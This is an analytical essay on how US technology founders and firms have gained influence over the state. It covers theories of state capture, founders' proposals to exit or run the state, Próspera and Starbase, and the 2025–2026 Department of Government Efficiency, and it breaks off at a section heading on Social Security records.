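# Technology leaders and the state: how corporate and political power have merged, and whether the result could become permanent

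## What state capture means and why technology firms are a special case

State capture happens when private actors shape the state's laws, rules and decisions to their own advantage, which goes further than winning favours under existing rules. The term comes from the post-communist countries of the 1990s, where newly rich businessmen paid to influence laws that parliaments were still writing. In the United States since 2024, the founders and heads of a few large technology firms have held government posts, run government systems, paid for election campaigns and helped to set the rules for their own industry. Critics call this capture, or oligarchy, and some researchers fear that advanced AI could make it permanent. Defenders see capable people repairing a slow bureaucracy, or citizens using the same political rights as everyone else.

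### Capture and its neighbours

*State Capture* (2025), a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, traces the term to attempts to explain what was going wrong in Eastern Europe's new democracies. The standard definition comes from a World Bank paper, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), which defines state capture as firms shaping the rules of the game through private payments to officials and politicians. The paper distinguishes this from influence, where firms shape the rules without paying anyone, and from administrative corruption, where they pay to change how existing rules are applied.

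A company captures part of the state when it pays to shape the rules, for example by paying legislators to write a privatisation law in its favour. Paying to get around an existing rule is administrative corruption. A driver who pays a policeman to forget a fine commits it, and so does a large company that bribes a minister for an exemption, because the regulation itself stays the same. In *State Capture in Transition*, a statement to South Africa's judicial inquiry into state capture, Hellman and Kaufmann argue that the distinction doesn't depend on the size of the bribe or the rank of the official.

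Hellman and colleagues measured state capture roughly, using a 1999 survey that asked managers at nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries whether private payments to parliaments, ministries, courts, central banks or parties had directly affected their business. In the countries with the most capture, firms that paid to shape the rules grew more than twice as fast as other firms, while the business sector as a whole grew less than half as fast as in low-capture countries. These are managers' own reports, and a correlation across countries can't establish causation, but the pattern is what one would expect if capture benefits the firms that engage in it and harms everyone else. The firms paying for influence were often new entrants, who used it to compete with incumbents that had inherited theirs.

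Read strictly, the payment requirement in the 2000 definition excludes most of what worries people about American politics, where lobbying and large-scale campaign spending are legal. Hellman and Kaufmann later argued that capture can be legal, since those who have captured the rules also decide what the law forbids, and they gave lobbying and campaign finance as examples. Results for Development's *State Capture Matters*, which introduces a new index by Kaufmann, drops the payment requirement and refers to "undue influence" at society's expense. It also notes that many scholars now count state actors among the possible captors. This helps with cases where the owner of a government contractor takes a government post and so is both a private and a state actor.

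On the wider measures the United States does rather badly. anticor.world's *State Capture Index Released*, a summary of Kaufmann's results, puts American state capture considerably higher than ordinary American corruption, and a 2004 survey of executives in 104 countries had already set the country apart from low-capture Scandinavia. But the wider definitions use the word "undue" where earlier ones used "illicit payment". People with different politics will disagree about what is undue, and much of the argument over the American cases is about that word.

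Four other things sit close to state capture.

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials who remain free to refuse. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) gives the example of Google, which spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, when its revenues were $80 billion. Lobbying gradually becomes capture when no opponent can make officials listen, or when officials have their own reasons not to refuse.

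An agency that rents cloud storage from a technology firm is making an ordinary purchase and gives up no authority, provided it can switch to another supplier. If switching would involve serious cost or delay, the agency has become dependent on its supplier, and the firm has bargaining power not set out in the contract.

Regulatory capture is the narrower case in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is meant to regulate. The economist George Stigler described it in 1971, and the World Bank researchers built on his work. Zingales cites a finding that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied, which is one possible sign of regulatory capture.

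A coup takes the offices of state themselves by illegal means, as the Chilean army did in 1973. Capture leaves the office-holders in their chairs. (An AI-enabled coup, in which advanced AI would replace the human supporters that a plotter needs, remains hypothetical.)

### How market power turns into political power

Economics textbooks mostly treat the firm as having no power. It buys, sells and signs contracts within rules it takes as given. This is about right for a small firm in a crowded market. Such a firm has no spare profits to spend on politics, and its share of the benefit from a better rule would not cover the cost of winning it, according to ProMarket, a blog that Zingales helps to edit.

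Zingales argues that a large firm with few rivals has more ways to influence government. It has profits to spend, but he thinks money matters less than its other advantages. A firm that will obviously still exist in ten years can make believable promises, such as a job for an official after public service. During the financial crisis, an offer from Citigroup was worth little because the bank might not survive, while JPMorgan Chase looked safe. A dominant firm may also be the main employer for a particular skill, and may own the data or media that shape its public image. These advantages give it influence without bribery, and may explain why recorded lobbying budgets are so small compared with what is at stake.

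The motive grows as well, because a firm with large profits and few competitors is a tempting target for politicians. The danger is greatest when the firm dominates because it entered the market first or because everyone already uses its product, since the state could then take the profits without destroying much of value. The firm therefore seeks political protection and uses it to keep competitors out. This preserves its market power, and the profits pay for seeking more protection. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

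His longest-running example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year trading monopoly from the English Crown in 1600. When Parliament licensed a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and regained its monopoly, supposedly for a few years. It used lobbying and bribes to keep the last part of that monopoly, on tea, until 1833.

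There is evidence for each half of the circle in modern America. More than 75 percent of US industries became more concentrated in the two decades before the paper, and there are well-documented cases of large firms getting the rule they wanted. But Zingales concedes that concentration need not mean market power, and the paper has no data following a single firm or industry through the whole circle. It is best to treat the circle as a risk with a plausible mechanism, whose strength depends on things such as independent courts, a free press and campaign finance law.

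The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, objects from the other direction that Zingales overlooks de facto government control of corporations. His account does leave room for it. He wants a balance of power, because a state that is too strong expropriates firms and firms that are too strong write the property rules for themselves, and he wants business to keep a political voice partly as a check on the state. The objection still matters, because when a government and a technology firm become entangled, it is often unclear which has more power over the other.

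### Why changing the rules may change little

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) model why reform can fail even when voters notice state capture and change the institutions. They distinguish de jure power, which comes from law and office, from de facto power, which a group has because of its wealth, weapons or ability to organise.

The model has a small elite and a much larger body of citizens, and economic rules can favour either group. Under the citizens' preferred rules, workers earn everything they produce. Under the elite's rules, wages are lower, some output is wasted, and the elite keeps the rest. The result is driven by the elite having far more at stake per person. In a made-up example, 1,000 workers each produce one unit, an elite of ten imposes its rules, a tenth of output is wasted, and workers get 60 percent of the remainder. Each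 worker then earns 0.54 instead of 1, a loss of 0.46, while each member of the elite gains 36. Members of the elite therefore have a strong reason to spend time and money fighting over the rules, and workers have little.

In every period the two groups compete, and the stronger one chooses the current economic rules and the next period's political system. Slightly simplified, their strength is:

- elite power = effectiveness of spending × total elite spending
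- citizen power = effectiveness of spending × total citizen spending + ω + η

Here ω is luck, meaning how well the citizens happen to organise at that moment. The term η is the advantage democracy gives the more numerous side, and is zero in a non-democracy.

In the model, democracy gives citizens extra political power, η. The elite would then lose more often, and because each member has so much at stake, it responds by spending more on de facto power, including bribes, control of parties and even paramilitaries. This extra spending cancels part of η. Under some conditions it cancels all of it, making rules that favour the elite exactly as likely in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If political systems are also harder to change than economic rules, the model can produce what the paper calls "captured democracy", where elections survive but the economic rules still favour the elite.

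Acemoglu and Robinson point to the American South after the Civil War. Slavery ended and the law gave former slaves the vote. Planters and their allies responded with disenfranchisement, lynching and limits on workers' movement. The low-wage plantation economy lasted well into the twentieth century.

The paper finds that a somewhat larger democratic advantage can make elite domination more likely, because elites would lose more in the future if they lost power and so have more reason to spend now. This pattern breaks only when democratic institutions are strong enough, and democracy can then sustain itself. The paper also suggests that reforming several institutions at once may work where a single reform fails.

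This is a theoretical model, so it shows what can happen under its assumptions but not how often it does. It also gives all members of the elite the same interest, which fits planters better than technology founders, who compete with one another and sometimes want opposite rules. The model still suggests that a repealed order or a closed office is not enough evidence that technology leaders have lost power. Either one changes de jure power, but the people who lost it may still have the money, the staff and the systems.

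### When one person holds the company's power

Zingales wrote in 2017 that corporations avoid taking sides between parties for fear of offending half their customers, and that rich individuals, rather than corporations, paid for campaigns. The distinction between corporations and rich individuals has weakened for technology firms. Julie Cohen argues in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) that this is because an individual already holds the company's power in many of these firms.

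Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, starts from the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's definition of oligarchs as people with enormous material resources that they can use to defend or increase their own wealth and position. In Winters's terms, an oligarch uses resources politically, with economic effects, while a capitalist uses them economically, with political effects, so wealth alone doesn't make someone an oligarch.

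The legal device that interests her most is the dual-class share. When an ordinary company sells stock to the public, it gets capital, and its managers become answerable to shareholders, who can vote them out or sell to a buyer who will. A dual-class company issues one kind of share to the public and keeps another, with extra votes, for insiders. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns ten of them, each carrying ten votes, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder owns 10 percent of the equity but casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 percent. The other shareholders cannot outvote the founder even if they all vote together, and a hostile bidder cannot buy control.

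Palantir, the data software company, has a third class of stock which, by Cohen's account, guarantees its three founders 49.99 percent of the votes between them. To defeat them, practically every other shareholder would have to vote, and vote the same way. Google and Facebook also used shares with extra votes to keep their founders in control, and SpaceX had a two-tier share structure while it was still private. Lawyers first developed extra-vote shares for businesses such as publishing, then used them against corporate raiders in the 1980s. The shares became a way to keep technology founders in charge only around 2000. Defenders say they let a founder pursue a long-term plan without answering for every bad quarter.

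Cohen concludes that at founder-controlled technology firms, "corporate choices are personal choices". The board can't easily restrain a founder who controls the votes. The law does little either, since American corporate officers are generally not personally liable for their companies' civil violations, and the company pays the fine. Government agencies, schools and other businesses have also come to rely on these firms for software, storage and communication. Like a railway baron, a technology founder may have both wealth and control of infrastructure, but may also have detailed, constantly updated data about users across much of the world.

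Cohen takes this further than her evidence warrants. She calls the platforms "personal sultanates" and says that their owners can sway elections, but she doesn't show how large the effect is. She admits that the share structure is neither necessary nor sufficient. Apple never had it, plenty of companies with it fail, and she counts the investor Marc Andreessen among the oligarchs although he runs no giant platform. The narrower claim that a founder's control of the votes removes one of the usual checks on a company's use of power still seems sound to me.

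She also argues that these men depend on a rich and capable state to enrich themselves, and that they want to rebuild parts of it in a form they can direct rather than simply reduce government. Ordinary regulatory capture would leave those institutions in place.

### Four questions for the cases

These theories suggest what to ask when a technology firm or its founder takes on a public role.

1. Which public function passed into private hands? Selling software to an agency is different from deciding whom the agency pays.
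2. Could the state replace the firm or overrule it, and at what cost?
3. Who checked it? Courts, legislators, competitors, employees and voters can all do so, and shareholders can where their votes count.
4. What has been reversed, in practice as well as on paper?

A few people appear repeatedly in this subject. Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir with its current chief executive, Alex Karp, and Marc Andreessen are prominent among the technology investors with plans for the state. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and its satellite internet service, Starlink, was the driving figure in the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and fell out with the Pentagon over limits on their use. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is involved in the contest over AI rules, as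 are Sam Altman's OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

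## Founders' proposals to leave, shrink or direct the state

Before most of these men had any role in running the government, several of them, and writers they read, had published what they wanted from it, and they disagreed. Peter Thiel and Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur who was later a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, hoped to get away from the state. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger, wants a single chief executive to run it. Alex Karp wants Silicon Valley to work for it and have a say in its purpose, and he wants the United States to consider bringing back conscription. These are different plans, although critics often treat them as one ideology.

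### Leaving

James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of the London *Times*, made the economic case for leaving the state in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997). They thought the size of governments depended on how much people can gain through violence. A factory can't easily move, so an industrial state could tax its owner heavily in return for protection. They predicted that once people earned and kept their wealth online, in encrypted money, a state that taxed them too much would lose them, and governments would have to compete for rich residents. Thiel wrote a preface for the 2020 edition.

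The premise that the state cannot reach wealth held on a network is weak. People and companies still have physical addresses, regulators oversee the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars, and American authorities have seized billions of dollars' worth of bitcoin.

In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for Cato Unbound, the online journal of a libertarian think tank, Thiel argued that libertarians should stop trying to win at politics and build technologies that would let them escape it. He had spent his student years trying to win people over to free markets, but the response to the 2008 financial crisis, which he saw as more debt and more government, convinced him that this was hopeless. He wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," because capitalism isn't popular with most people. He thought American politics had been going the wrong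 way since 1920, as welfare recipients multiplied and women gained the vote, two groups he considered hard for libertarians to win.

Thiel proposed three places to escape to: the internet, space and the ocean. He had co-founded PayPal in the hope of creating an online currency free of government control, but he said an online escape might be more imaginary than real. He didn't expect much in space before the second half of this century. Settlements on the ocean, or "seasteads", seemed more realistic to him, and he supported Patri Friedman's project to build them. He rejected the idea that technology would guarantee freedom by itself.

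The remark about women drew the most anger. Thiel answered in a note that no class of people should lose the vote, but that he had little hope voting would make things better. That addresses suffrage, but his main argument has a different problem. Thiel shows at most that voters reject his economic programme. This puts democracy in conflict with freedom only if freedom is defined largely as free markets, and a voter who thinks labour law makes her freer has no reason to accept that definition.

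*Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump* (Chait, 2016) describes how Thiel went from writing about private islands to endorsing Donald Trump at the Republican convention and giving more than a million dollars to elect him.

In a 2013 talk to would-be founders, transcribed as *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit Lyrics*, Srinivasan described the idea using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice, trying to change an organisation from within, and exit, leaving it. A customer can complain or shop elsewhere, and a citizen can vote or emigrate, as Srinivasan's father did when he left India. Srinivasan argued that Larry Page and Sergey Brin could never have reformed Microsoft as two new employees among 26,000, so they started Google, and Microsoft then had to imitate them. He called the United States the Microsoft of nations and wanted founders to build "an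 opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology".

He argues that people can leave the existing system partially, by working remotely or holding bitcoin, without moving to an island. Those who like the system can stay in it undisturbed, and they may even gain, because they can copy the experiments that work without having taken the risk. This part of the argument seems reasonable to me, and it is much milder than Thiel's.

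His forecasts were worse. He said it was no longer clear that the US government could ban what it wanted to, and he expected software to take over much of what regulators do. One of his examples was Aereo, which let people watch broadcast television without paying the broadcasters. Aereo lost at the Supreme Court the next year and shut down. Uber and Airbnb, also on his list, did change local rules, but largely through voice, by lobbying and negotiating with governments.

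Srinivasan's book *The Network State* (2022) sets out steps for carrying out the talk's proposal. An online community with strong shared aims learns to act together and crowdfunds pieces of land around the world. It then runs a cryptographically auditable census of its members, their income and their property, to convince sceptics that it is real. Next it seeks diplomatic recognition from existing states and, once one government has granted it, gradually negotiates for sovereignty. The book's longer definition of a network state also includes a cryptocurrency, a government that members consent to, and "a recognized founder".

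The hard step is gaining recognition from existing states. Srinivasan concedes that a new country can't have it at the start, and hopes it will come as the country grows. But some existing state would have to give up authority over land and taxpayers, and still honor the agreement after its next election.

He generally answers the charge that this is rule by the rich by saying that members consent to it. But the neighbours haven't joined, so they haven't consented. Schneider, in *Notes on old religion for new network sovereigns*, agrees with much of the book but objects to a community that claims exclusive authority over people or land. He draws on Catholic teaching that land is a common inheritance, which private owners hold with obligations to everyone else, and he would prefer overlapping forms of belonging.

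Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, doubt that exit is the aim at all. They argue that the founders want to consolidate political power and that they use the state to do it. Their best example is Praxis, a start-up that wants to found a country. Its founder, Dryden Brown, went to Greenland to try to buy it and found that the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought". Technology billionaires then encouraged the Trump administration to acquire the island. If that is the method, exit requires the help of a very powerful state. (Atal also writes that Praxis governs enclaves from Nigeria to Honduras, which seems to mix it up with other projects that share its investors.)

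### Running the state like a company

Yarvin began writing in the 2000s under the name Mencius Moldbug. On his first blog, Unqualified Reservations, he proposed "Patchwork", a world of small states, each owned by shareholders and run by a chief executive with full powers. As a safeguard, a secret board could dismiss the chief executive and, if he resisted, use cryptographic keys to disable all of the government's weapons, down to the small arms, according to a New Yorker profile quoted in *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America*.

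Yarvin has also argued since at least 2008 for retiring US federal employees, to change the regime rather than to save money, according to The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings*. He thought nine out of ten would gladly accept retirement on full pay. By 2012 he was calling this RAGE, short for Retire All Government Employees.

Yarvin set out the fullest version of his proposal in *The butterfly revolution* (2022), a post on his newsletter Gray Mirror. Trump's supporters would first build a complete alternative government in private, with staff ready for every important field. After winning an election, they would install it all at once. Trump would act as chairman of the board and pick an experienced executive, who would run the executive branch "without any interference from the Congress or courts" and probably take over state and local governments as well. The new regime would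 close most important institutions, public and private, and replace them. Yarvin compared its powers to those the Allied occupiers held in Germany and Japan in 1945. He said that Trump would never carry out the plan, but that someone should.

Yarvin insists that all this would be legal. He argues that the Constitution makes the president the chief executive of the executive branch, so respecting the bills Congress passes and the opinions courts issue is only one of his several duties. Voters who dislike the result can vote him out, Yarvin says. In his plan, the president calls his supporters into the streets at the start of his term if other institutions resist.

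The weakest premise in Yarvin's proposal is that the chief executive could still be removed. An ordinary company's chief executive answers to a board, courts, creditors and customers who can go elsewhere. Yarvin would remove most of these checks on his executive but keep elections. However, states and counties run elections in the United States, and his executive would probably control those governments too. Founders with extra-vote shares, whom Cohen worries about, have less freedom than this executive would, since a court can still rule against their companies.

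Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a related objection in *Moldbug Sold Out*. Yarvin's early theory at least included a board that could remove a bad ruler. Alexander argues that Trump hasn't created anything like it and won't, so the early theory gives no reason to be relaxed about an actual strongman. *The Anti-Democratic Impulse*, a post on the political blog Outside the Beltway, points out that a prime minister with a parliamentary majority can already carry out a coherent plan while still facing public debate and the voters. A prime minister presumably wouldn't satisfy Yarvin, because he or she inherits the same permanent civil service, which Yarvin considers the real government. But that is an argument for making officials easier to direct, not for a ruler whom courts can't stop.

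Some links between these proposals and people in office are well documented. Prokop (2022), in *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger?*, reports that J.D. Vance, then a Senate candidate and now vice president, had cited Yarvin, and that in 2021 Vance urged Trump to fire "every single midlevel bureaucrat" and replace them with "our people". Thiel paid for much of Vance's Senate campaign, and his venture fund invested in Yarvin's software company. According to The Bulwark, a Department of Government Efficiency adviser told the Washington Post that people in the department had read Yarvin.

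The claim that the department was carrying out Yarvin's plan is weaker. The Nerd Reich's *'Reboot' Revealed* calls the department a "rebranded version of RAGE" and points to demands for mass resignations and staff locked out of their offices. These actions do resemble Yarvin's plan, but many conservatives had wanted a smaller civil service for decades without reading him, so the resemblance doesn't show whose ideas Elon Musk was following. Showing that would take a memo or testimony from someone who planned the cuts.

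### Directing the state through partnership

Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, want Silicon Valley to work with the government again. Their book *The Technological Republic* (2025) criticises founders who saw the United States as a dying empire that mustn't get in the way of their own rise, which is close to a direct attack on exit. The essay *Our Straussian Techocracy*, in the journal Liberties, also distinguishes the book from ideas about network states and American monarchs, and calls its aim of realigning Silicon Valley with the rest of the country admirable.

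Karp and Zamiska argue that Washington's money and wartime needs built the early technology industry. Companies around what is now Silicon Valley made reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's satellites, and for a time after the Second World War a single California county produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. The government later withdrew from large projects of this kind, and engineers went to work on advertising, shopping and social media. They conclude that the engineering elite has an obligation to help defend the country and to help define its "national project", meaning its values and what it stands for.

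The obligation to help defend the country is a reason to take military contracts, but helping to define the national project is a claim to political leadership. The history doesn't adequately support that claim, because scientists in the 1940s worked on problems that elected officials had set. Karp and Zamiska know that many readers will be uneasy about blending business with national purpose. They answer that "purity comes at a cost" and that people who build such important technology have a responsibility to expose and defend their views. That responsibility is a good reason for executives to state their views publicly, but it doesn't explain who should overrule them when they are wrong.

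In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary on X, which drew 32 million views, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. The points in Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief* go well beyond software:

- Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt" and must take part in its defence.
- Adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, so the question is who builds them and for what purpose.
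- The country should seriously consider ending the all-volunteer military, so that everyone shares the risk of the next war.
- Germany and Japan should undo their postwar disarmament.
- Technology companies must help to address violent crime.
- People who enter public life deserve more grace and more privacy.
- Some cultures have produced wonders, while others are "regressive and harmful".

The last of these drew the most scrutiny, partly because Palantir supplies the US immigration enforcement agency. DW's *Palantir* (2026) reported that critics saw "techno-fascism" in the text. Cas Mudde, a scholar of the far right, used much the same word and urged European governments to drop the company. I think the label is too strong for the 22 points, because none calls for ending elections or ignoring courts. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, Karpf (2026) was less alarmed, at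 least by the format, because the book had already seemed like something that should have been a tweet.

Don Moynihan, who studies public administration, makes a more useful criticism in *Power without accountability*. He argues that the text would join government to Silicon Valley without making the new partners answerable to anyone. He notes that every position Palantir takes also suits its business. An AI arms race pays the company better than AI regulation would, and a government with fewer civil servants needs more contractors. Karp's reply, in a *Wired* interview, is that Palantir has put principles before profits by refusing to work with China and Russia. Moynihan doubts that this cost much, because a US security contractor could hardly have worked for the country's main adversaries anyway. He would give the company more credit if it fought Washington as Anthropic has.

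Moynihan is less convincing on the civil service. The text says that public servants "need not be our priests" and that a business that paid its staff as the federal government does would struggle. Moynihan reads this as scorn for overpaid officials. Quiroz-Gutierrez reads it as an argument that teachers and government workers should get competitive pay instead of being expected to serve a higher cause, which fits the wording better. Moynihan's larger complaint still holds. The text asks the public to be gentler with people who enter public life, at a time when many technology executives are doing so, and none of its 22 points explains how courts, Congress or auditors should supervise a contractor.

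I think the weakest premise is that a debt to the country is owed to whichever administration is buying the technology. Under point seven, Americans can go on debating a war while engineers build whatever the marines ask for. That rule is sensible for rifles but works less well for software that can track people inside the country, because people often dispute whether the government should have such software at all.

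Karp's ties to the government are documented, unlike Yarvin's supposed influence on the federal staff cuts. Palantir holds large federal contracts, Moynihan describes Karp as a Trump donor, and the Army has made some Palantir executives reserve officers. None of this shows that officials adopted the book's ideas, since they may just have wanted Palantir's software.

### Próspera

Próspera, a private jurisdiction on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the closest thing to a working test of exit from the state. It grew out of the economist Paul Romer's proposal for "charter cities", new towns in poor countries under outside administration. Honduras's Congress passed a law allowing such cities in 2011, and the Supreme Court struck it down the next year. Congress then removed four of the five judges on the court's constitutional chamber and passed a revised version in 2013. Romer had already left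 the project, complaining that it lacked transparency.

The 2013 law created Zones for Employment and Economic Development, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. A zone could write its own civil and commercial rules, set up its own courts, collect its own taxes and run its own police, powers that most countries don't give their provinces. Honduran criminal law still applied. A committee supervised the zones, and the president named its first members.

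Honduras Próspera Inc., a Delaware company headed by Erick Brimen, opened its zone to residents and businesses in 2020. Its investors include Pronomos Capital, a fund run by Patri Friedman that has received money from Thiel, Andreessen and Srinivasan. Residents sign a contract with the zone and pay an annual fee. A business can choose a developed country from a list and follow its regulations, or propose its own.

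Próspera's charter lets the company's appointees block any change to the rules. It provides for a council of nine, with five elected members and four whom the company appoints, and changing the rules takes a two-thirds majority, or six votes. The five elected members therefore need the support of at least one appointee.

Defenders say that nobody has to live in the zone, the company bought its land from willing sellers, and Honduras badly needs the investment and jobs. Residents of Crawfish Rock, the village next door, feared losing their homes because the law allowed the state to expropriate land for a zone. The company promised never to use this power, but the villagers had no vote on the council and could only trust that promise.

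Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after campaigning against the zones, and in April 2022 Congress unanimously repealed the law. That December the company filed a claim for about $10.7 billion at the World Bank's arbitration centre for investment disputes, under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. It argued that Honduras had guaranteed it 50 years of legal stability. The sum was around a third of the country's annual output and far more than the company had raised from investors. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning, but Próspera kept operating.

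Honduras has since withdrawn from the arbitration centre, but this doesn't end cases already under way. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. The ruling let the case go ahead but did not decide whether Honduras owes any money. Nasry Asfura, whose National Party created the zones, became president in January 2026, which ought to make a settlement easier than under Castro.

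Investors have a fair point. A poor country that can break a 50-year promise after nine years will find it harder to attract investment, and compensation for money actually spent would be reasonable. But the promise came from a Congress that had just removed the judges who stood in its way, and voters rejected it when they had the chance. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, Honduras took back the zone's de jure power twice, through its legislature and its highest court. The company still had its land, its investors and a very large claim against the state.

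### Starbase and the freedom cities

SpaceX's launch site at the southern tip of Texas became a city by a much more ordinary route, a local election. Texas law lets residents of a small area petition for a vote on incorporating as a city. Residents of the site voted to incorporate on 3 May 2025, by 212 votes to 6. Only the fewer than 300 people living inside the boundary could vote, and most of them worked for SpaceX or were related to someone who did. Bobby Peden, a SpaceX vice president, ran for mayor unopposed. The candidates for the two commissioner posts also ran unopposed and had ties to the company.

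Starbase gained the usual powers of a small Texas city, including zoning, building permits, local roads and a property tax. Within weeks it warned some landowners that a new zoning plan might end their right to keep using their property as they had. Texas legislators also considered a bill to let the city close the nearby public beach for launches on weekdays. That decision had belonged to the county, whose officials answer to several hundred thousand people.

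Atal and colleagues reported that documents promoting Starbase before the vote said a company town would appoint its own environmental regulators and shield operations from lawsuits by non-residents. A Texas city can't do much of that, because state and federal environmental law still apply and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses the launches. Texas could also take away the city's powers by statute without facing a treaty claim. Starbase is therefore a far smaller transfer of authority than Próspera. Its weakness is that most residents who want to vote against the mayor would be voting against their own employer or a relative's.

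American proposals for zones closer to Próspera have made less progress. In 2021 Nevada's governor, Steve Sisolak, proposed "Innovation Zones", in which a technology company that bought at least 78 square miles and invested $1 billion could impose taxes and create courts and school districts. Atal and colleagues trace the plan to Jeffrey Berns, a cryptocurrency millionaire who owned land in the state. The plan met an immediate backlash, and Sisolak soon backed away from it.

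Trump revived the idea in 2023, when he promised a contest to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. After he returned to office, the Freedom Cities Coalition, a lobbying group with close ties to Próspera, said it was meeting administration officials and working on legislation. The versions under discussion would exempt a city from many federal rules, so companies could, for example, run drug trials or build reactors without the usual approvals. An executive order could make some land available, but only Congress can suspend statutes such as the food and drug laws. By the end of 2025, Congress had not passed a bill to create such a city.

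## The Department of Government Efficiency, 2025–2026

Freedom cities stalled because only Congress can suspend a statute, but the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) needed no vote in Congress. Donald Trump created it from an existing White House unit on his first day back in office. Elon Musk, who had suggested the idea during Trump's 2024 campaign and helped fund the campaign, led DOGE for about four months. He continued to run SpaceX and Tesla while helping to direct cuts at the agencies responsible for his companies' federal contracts and for federal investigations into them.

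### An office without a statute

Only Congress can create a cabinet department. Trump instead used Executive Order 14158 of 20 January 2025 (Federal Register, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"*, 2025). The order renamed the US Digital Service, a team of technologists founded in 2014 to improve government software, as the US DOGE Service. It also set up a temporary organisation within the service that would close on 4 July 2026. Every agency head had 30 days to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a team lead, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Agencies also had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

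The only purpose Trump gave in that order was better technology. Over the following weeks, he issued further orders telling agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs, consult their DOGE team leads about hiring, and work with the teams to identify regulations, contracts, grants and leases to end. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists these orders in *DOGE* (2026), its review of the project's staffing.

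Formally, the teams only gave advice, and agency heads made the decisions. Musk's position was less clear. He joined the White House as a senior adviser to the president and a special government employee, a temporary official who may serve up to 130 days a year. The administration told courts that he held no post in the DOGE Service and had no authority to make government decisions. In the same month, Trump said publicly that Musk was leading the effort. Amy Gleason was the service's acting administrator from 18 February, but the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told Congress in June that Steve Davis, a longtime Musk lieutenant, had led it.

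Under the Constitution, a person who exercises significant federal authority must hold a properly created office, and the Senate must confirm the most senior officers. An adviser needs neither. In March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang in Maryland found that Musk had probably acted as an officer without being one when DOGE closed the headquarters of USAID, the foreign aid agency. An appeals court suspended Chuang's order ten days later because it saw too little evidence that Musk, rather than officials with the legal power, had made the decisions. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, agency heads kept the de jure power, and the lawsuits were about how much de facto power Musk had over them.

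Musk and Davis both left in May 2025. In November Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, though he said its principles remained. The temporary organisation ended on schedule on 4 July 2026, but the DOGE Service has no end date. GAO identified three of its staff, Gleason among them, who started on loan to an agency and had become employees of that agency by March 2025.

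### Payments, staff, contracts and foreign aid

DOGE's first target was the Treasury system that sends out nearly all federal payments, more than $5 trillion a year. Anyone who controls the system could in principle stop money that Congress has approved without asking the agency spending it. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, left in late January 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access to the system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then granted that access. The department described it as read-only, but later told a court that it had briefly and mistakenly given one engineer the ability to change records in one database, and that it had found no sign he used it. A federal judge in New York restricted the team's access until its members completed training and vetting.

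Control of personnel systems let DOGE reach every civil servant at once. On 28 January the personnel office emailed about two million federal employees an offer to resign and keep their pay until September. The subject line, "Fork in the Road", was the one Musk had used at Twitter in 2022. About 75,000 people accepted in the first round, and the total reached roughly 154,000 by the summer. In February agencies also fired about 25,000 people still in their trial period, who had weaker legal protection. Two judges ordered agencies to take many of them back, but higher courts suspended those orders. In July the Supreme Court let agencies plan larger layoffs while a lawsuit challenging them continued.

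Contracts and grants were easier to end than jobs. The government can terminate a contract "for convenience" at any time, but it then owes the contractor settlement costs. It can generally end a grant that no longer fits an agency's priorities, depending on the terms. By April 2025, DOGE had already listed 92 percent of the grants and 65 percent of the contracts that it would eventually list as terminated.

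DOGE went furthest at USAID. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day, and over the first weekend of February DOGE staff got into the agency's offices and systems after two security officials who had tried to stop them were put on leave. Musk posted that he had spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper. In March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had cancelled 83 percent of its programmes, and in July the State Department took over what remained. Critics argued that only Congress could abolish USAID, because a 1998 law had recognised it as an independent agency. The administration called the change a reorganisation. Congress never voted to close the agency, but that July it did cancel about $8 billion of foreign aid money.

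### The Social Security records

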